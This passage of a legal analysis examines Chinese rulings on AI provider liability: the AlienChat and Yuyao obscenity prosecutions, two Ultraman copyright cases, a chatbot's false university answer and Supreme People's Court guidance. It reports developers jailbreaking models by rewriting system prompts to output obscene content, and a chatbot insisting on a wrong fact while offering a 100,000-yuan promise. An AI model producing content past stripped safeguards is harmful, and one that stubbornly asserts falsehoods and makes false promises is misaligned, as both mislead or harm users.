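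A test in 2026 also poses a practical problem because the supplier may have changed or withdrawn the models AlienChat used in 2023. An operator that expects to dispute causation would have to save its prompts, settings and model versions while the service is running.

### The appeal verdict

The Shanghai No. 1 Intermediate People's Court adjourned its first hearing in January 2026 to consider whether experts should explain the technology. It heard the case again in May and ruled on 3 December, leaving both sentences unchanged but altering the offence. Beijing News's *国内首起AI开发者涉黄获刑案二审宣判，罪名微调、刑期不变* (2026) traces how often the authorities had already changed their minds about what Wang, the pseudonym of one developer, had done:

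| Stage | Offence |
|---|---|
| Police open the case | Illegal use of an information network |
| Police detain Wang | Producing obscene material for profit |
| Prosecutors approve his arrest | Producing and disseminating obscene material for profit; illegal use of an information network |
| Police hand over the case | Producing obscene material for profit; illegal use of an information network |
| Prosecutors bring charges | Disseminating obscene material for profit |
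| Trial court convicts | Producing obscene material for profit |
| Appeal court convicts | Producing and disseminating obscene material for profit |

Producing material usually involves more control than disseminating it, because a producer decides what the material contains, while a disseminator may only pass on what somebody else made. A chatbot's operator fits neither description well, because the operator doesn't write the answers and nobody else has written them before the user asks.

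The trial court chose "producing" partly because the Interim Measures give providers a producer's responsibility. It accepted that private chats didn't circulate in the usual sense, but considered the harm serious because of the number of obscene chats, the number of members and the money involved.

Beijing News learned of the appeal verdict from a defendant's family, and Yangtse Evening Post's *“国内首例AI服务提供者涉黄案”二审宣判* (2026) relied on Zhou. Neither newspaper gives the court's reasons on causation or control. Since the court kept "producing" in the offence, it presumably accepted that the developers had enough control to count as producers. Its reason for adding "disseminating" is less clear, but it may have had the public rankings of characters in mind. If it meant that sending an answer to one paying user is dissemination, the same could apply to every chatbot that sends an unlawful answer.

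The change didn't have to affect the sentences, because Article 363 of China's Criminal Law lists producing and disseminating obscene material for profit as forms of a single offence, with the same ranges of punishment.

### The Yuyao image generator

A court in Yuyao, Zhejiang province, reasoned much as the AlienChat trial court had. The main defendant, Zheng, had been a leading AI programmer at a large game company. He and five others bypassed a model's restrictions by rewriting its system prompt and by other technical means. Their service opened on a foreign platform in January 2025. It sold sexual chats with preset characters and let users spend points on images.

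The defendants argued that users had chosen the characters and typed the instructions. The court replied that users could act only within a framework the defendants had built. It found that the defendants had substantial control over the output and that their conduct had directly caused it, according to Legal Daily's *“训练”AI模型输出淫秽图片牟利，开发者获刑* (2026). All six were fined and received sentences ranging from three years and one month to three years and ten months. None appealed.

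Judge Zhu Zhanglin, who handled the case, said that generative models usually have filters against unlawful content and aren't criminal tools in themselves. In her view, the defendants turned a general tool into a criminal one by repeatedly testing and breaking its limits. This reasoning depends on what the defendants did to the safeguards, so it wouldn't easily apply to a company that left its safeguards intact but whose users found a way past them.

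Reports of the scale differ. OECD's *Chinese Court Sentences Six for Using Jailbroken AI* (2026), a machine-written summary in a database of AI incidents, refers to hundreds of thousands of illicit images. Legal Daily gives a total of more than 370,000 still images and 6,000 animated ones. Assessors examined a random sample of 12,500 still images and judged more than 9,000 obscene. They also examined all the animated images and judged more than 5,000 obscene. If the sample was representative, about 72% of all the still images, or roughly 270,000, were obscene. The OECD summary's figure is therefore a reasonable estimate, but the assessors confirmed only about 14,000 obscene images.

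The service earned $24,000, or about six cents per image. Zhu said that courts should consider how easily AI inflates the number of images when they set a sentence. She would also distinguish images made in bulk from those made on request, and public distribution from closed chats. A provider's control over the output determines whether it counts as a producer, but these other facts affect the severity of its sentence.

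### Ultraman and the measure nobody took

Most companies don't dismantle their model's safeguards. Two copyright cases about Ultraman, a Japanese superhero, concern companies that simply did too little.

The Guangzhou Internet Court decided the earlier case, about a website that offered AI chat and image generation, on 8 February 2024. Ma, Xu and Wu (2026) explain in *Trade Marks and Copyright 2026* that the service could draw Ultraman when a user's request contained the word "Ultraman". The court found that this infringed copyright. The company had rented its model from another developer and offered users no complaints channel or warning about infringement.

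The Guangzhou court matched its orders to what the company could do. It refused to make the company delete Ultraman pictures from the training data, because the company hadn't trained the model. But it required the company to block keywords until ordinary prompts about Ultraman no longer produced infringing images, and to pay 10,000 yuan. The blocking order is a duty to achieve a result, though a narrow one that covers one character and normal use.

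The second case, in Hangzhou, involved a platform on which users could train and share add-ons for an image model. These add-ons use a method called low-rank adaptation, or LoRA. Instead of changing a model's large table of weights W, the software trains two much thinner tables, B and A, and adds their product:

W′ = W + BA

If W has 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns, it contains a million numbers. With a width of eight, B and A together contain only 16,000. The base model stays the same, so an operator can delete the add-on without retraining.

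Users had uploaded Ultraman pictures, trained add-ons on them and published the results. The platform didn't produce infringing images from the word "Ultraman" alone, but it did so reliably with one of these add-ons. The fault therefore came from a separate file that the platform hosted and could remove.

Because users supplied the pictures and decided what to generate and publish, the trial court accepted that the platform couldn't fully control the process and had no general duty to check everything in advance. It still found the platform at fault, based on what a reasonable company in the same industry would have noticed and done, and held it liable for helping its users infringe. The court awarded the rights holder 30,000 of the 300,000 yuan it had requested, and an appeal court upheld the decision.

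Mondaq's *生成式人工智能服务提供者的著作权侵权责任认定*, a legal commentary on the case, describes the facts the court considered. Ultraman is famous, the images appeared prominently on the platform's home page, and other users could reuse the add-ons, which multiplied the infringement. The platform sold memberships and rewarded users who shared add-ons. Its terms of service stated that it didn't review what users uploaded or published.

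After the lawsuit began, the platform quickly blocked words such as "Ultraman" and started checking for infringement. The court took this as evidence that the platform could have done so earlier at a reasonable cost. Looking at a company's own conduct is a practical way to distinguish inability from choice because the court doesn't need to predict what the technology can do.

The method has two weaknesses. First, it may discourage companies from repairing a fault while a lawsuit is pending. To avoid this problem, American federal courts generally don't admit later repairs as proof of negligence, though they may admit them to prove that a precaution was feasible if the defendant disputes it. Second, blocking a word shows only that the company could try. Users may get around the block. The company also knows which word to block after a lawsuit, but beforehand it would have had to think of Ultraman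 along with thousands of other characters. The second weakness matters little in this case because the images were on the home page.

In a third Hangzhou case, the operator had designed its service around the disputed content. Its writing tool offered a function named after Xiaohongshu, a social network known for personal recommendations, and produced made-up first-person accounts of using products. The trial court found unfair competition and awarded Xiaohongshu's operator 200,000 yuan. The appeal court held that neutral technology can be used in ways that aren't neutral. It considered whether the service was generative, whether it was aimed at a specific setting, whether it steered users towards the content and whether it made money from that content.

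### A wrong answer about a university

The Hangzhou Internet Court was more lenient when a general chatbot got a fact wrong. In June 2025, a user asked about applying to a university and received false information about one of its campuses. When he objected, the chatbot insisted that it was right and offered him 100,000 yuan if it was wrong. 浙江法治报 (2026), a Zhejiang legal newspaper, reports that the chatbot admitted the mistake after he showed it the university's own information, and suggested that he sue in the Hangzhou Internet Court. He sued there for 9,999 yuan.

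The court ruled that the promise bound nobody. An AI system isn't a legal person, so it can't make a declaration of its own or act as the company's agent. The circumstances also didn't turn its words into a promise by the company.

The court also refused to apply the no-fault rule for defective products, because this would burden providers too heavily and hold back the industry, so the user had to show fault. He claimed only financial loss, so he couldn't rely on damage to something like his health or reputation to show that the company had acted unlawfully. The court therefore had to decide whether the company had breached its duty of care.

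The court dismissed the claim in January 2026 because, according to Mondaq's *AI“犯错”，谁之过？* (2026), the company had clearly explained the service's limits and done enough to make its answers basically reliable. Ivy Liang of the law firm Gowling WLG notes that neither side appealed and the judgment is final.

This ruling is the clearest example of a court accepting that a provider did what it could and failed anyway. The company may have been able to prevent the error, for instance by making the chatbot look up campuses on official websites. But the court didn't require every possible improvement, so the ruling protects providers that make a reasonable effort, which is easier to prove than true inability.

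It is less certain whether a chatbot's provider owes a stricter duty for prohibited content. Mondaq's article advises companies that they must strictly review toxic, harmful and unlawful information, but it doesn't attribute this to the court. The claim concerned a wrong campus, which isn't prohibited content, so the court didn't need a stricter duty to decide it. If the court had described one anyway, a later court could more easily depart from it.

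People's Court Daily's *技术不是“免责牌”，人工智能提供者需承担更多社会责任* (2026) mentions another case, in which a court held the provider liable after its AI system made up a criminal accusation. The type of harm may explain the different result, since a false accusation damages a person's reputation, which Chinese civil law protects directly. If so, a pharmacist whom a chatbot falsely accuses of fraud has a better claim than a student it misinforms, even though the provider had no more control over one answer than the other.

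### What the Supreme People's Court told judges to ask

On 7 September 2026, China's Supreme People's Court issued guidance for judges on AI disputes, *关于依法审理涉人工智能纠纷案件的意见*. Unless a statute provides otherwise, a civil claimant must show that the defendant was at fault. When judges assess fault, they consider what the developer or provider did to prevent harm, what was technically possible, and how far the user could foresee and control the damage. Judges should also take account of differences in control between general and specialised models, and between open and closed ones.

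Article 7 applies when a chatbot's output violates somebody's reputation, privacy or similar rights. The victim sends the provider a notice with initial evidence and proof of identity. If the provider doesn't promptly take the necessary measures, such as stopping the content, it is liable for the damage. If a user maliciously manipulated the model into producing the content, the user is liable too.

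Zhou Jiahai, who heads the court's research office, said that a provider can't know in advance what every user will type, and that there is too much output to predict, review and block item by item. After a notice, the provider knows what to look for. The Beijing News commentary *最高法为AI划红线，划出创新的确定性* (2026) also quotes the judge Li Jian as saying that liability in copyright cases should match a party's ability to control the content and its duty of care.

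The notice rule treats a provider much like a website that hosts other people's posts, which is hard to reconcile with the producer rule in Article 9 of the Interim Measures. A regulator or criminal court could therefore treat a company as a producer, while a court hearing a defamation case treats it as something closer to a platform. Under the notice rule, a victim may also bear the harm done before the notice, unless the provider was already at fault for another reason.

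Notice works best for harms with an identifiable victim. The pharmacist can discover the false accusation and report it, but nobody has an obvious reason to complain about a private obscene chat between a willing adult and a chatbot. AlienChat ran for about ten months before a user's report ended it.

The guidance also makes control easier to investigate. In copyright cases, a developer that denies infringement must provide evidence about its training data, training process and how its model works. If a party withholds records without good reason, the judge can accept the other side's claim about what they contain. When AI output is the evidence, judges consider how the prompt was worded, whether repeated tests give consistent results and how the filters work, according to AFD China's *最高法《AI纠纷意见》出炉，企业该注意哪些知识产权问题？* (2026). Judges could examine the AlienChat prompts in much the same way.

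### The questions behind the rulings

The courts applied criminal, copyright and general civil law, but they asked similar questions about the operator:

| Case | Did it weaken safeguards? | Did it know, or should it have known? | What could it have done? | Did it do so? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlienChat | Yes | Yes, from its own prompts | Keep the model's limits and check the chats | No | Prison |
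| Yuyao | Yes | Yes, from its own design | Keep the model's limits | No | Prison |
| Guangzhou Ultraman | No | It should have | Block keywords, warn users and take complaints | Not adequately | 10,000 yuan |
| Hangzhou Ultraman | No | It should have, from its home page | Block keywords and remove add-ons | Only after the lawsuit | 30,000 yuan |
| Hangzhou false answer | No | Not about this error | Warn users and improve reliability | Yes | No liability |

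The crime in the AlienChat and Yuyao cases requires an intention to profit. In the Hangzhou Ultraman case, the court expected more care because the service earned income. But almost every operator of a commercial chatbot earns money from it or hopes to, so profit alone doesn't distinguish careless operators from careful ones.

Weakening safeguards is the strongest evidence of choice, because it is deliberate and leaves a record. But operators can weaken safeguards to different degrees. An operator might tell its companion characters to be affectionate, to stop lecturing users or to stay in their role whatever happens. Each instruction could make sexual content somewhat more likely without permitting it. AlienChat's developers claimed they wanted livelier characters, and a court might have believed them if their prompts hadn't expressly allowed explicit sex.

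### The careful operator

No ruling in the table involves an operator that did everything feasible and still produced prohibited content. The operators in the two obscenity cases had removed safeguards, and the operator that won had made an ordinary factual mistake.

Suppose a company files its chatbot, keeps the model's safeguards, passes every test and runs a good output filter, but one user in ten million still receives a separatist slogan. The company earns money from the service and knows from its tests that a few such answers will get through. If statistical knowledge is enough, it foresaw the slogan just as AlienChat's developers foresaw obscene chats. However, AlienChat's developers had raised the rate of obscene chats themselves and could have lowered it by deleting a few lines.

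A criminal court would probably acquit the company. The obscenity offence requires intent, and the Supreme People's Court's guidance reserves severe punishment for those who deliberately use AI to commit crimes and urges caution about innovative work. Other offences might apply to a political slogan, but intent would be hard to show when the company had spent money trying to prevent the answer.

A regulator's decision is harder to predict. The slogan breaches the wording of the Interim Measures. The company could avoid a fine if it proved that it wasn't at fault, and Zhou Jiahai's point about the volume of output would help it do so. But he was explaining the rules for private claims, and neither he nor the guidance exempts providers from the ban on political content. Even without a fine, the regulator could order the company to correct the problem.

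The burden of proof could decide such a case. Prosecutors have to prove that a defendant committed a crime, and civil claimants usually have to prove fault, though the rules on withheld records help them. To avoid an administrative fine, however, a company has to prove that it was not at fault. On the same facts, it might therefore win in court but lose before the regulator because it hadn't kept its test results.

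The courts also haven't settled how burdensome a measure can be before it stops being feasible. Blocking the word "Ultraman" is almost no burden, so the Hangzhou court didn't need to set a limit. A second filter that halves the number of banned answers but blocks 100,000 lawful ones a day would be a much harder case. The Hangzhou court's comparison with other companies in the industry helps only if some of them already use such a filter, and a large cloud company may be able to afford one when a small company that rents its model can't.
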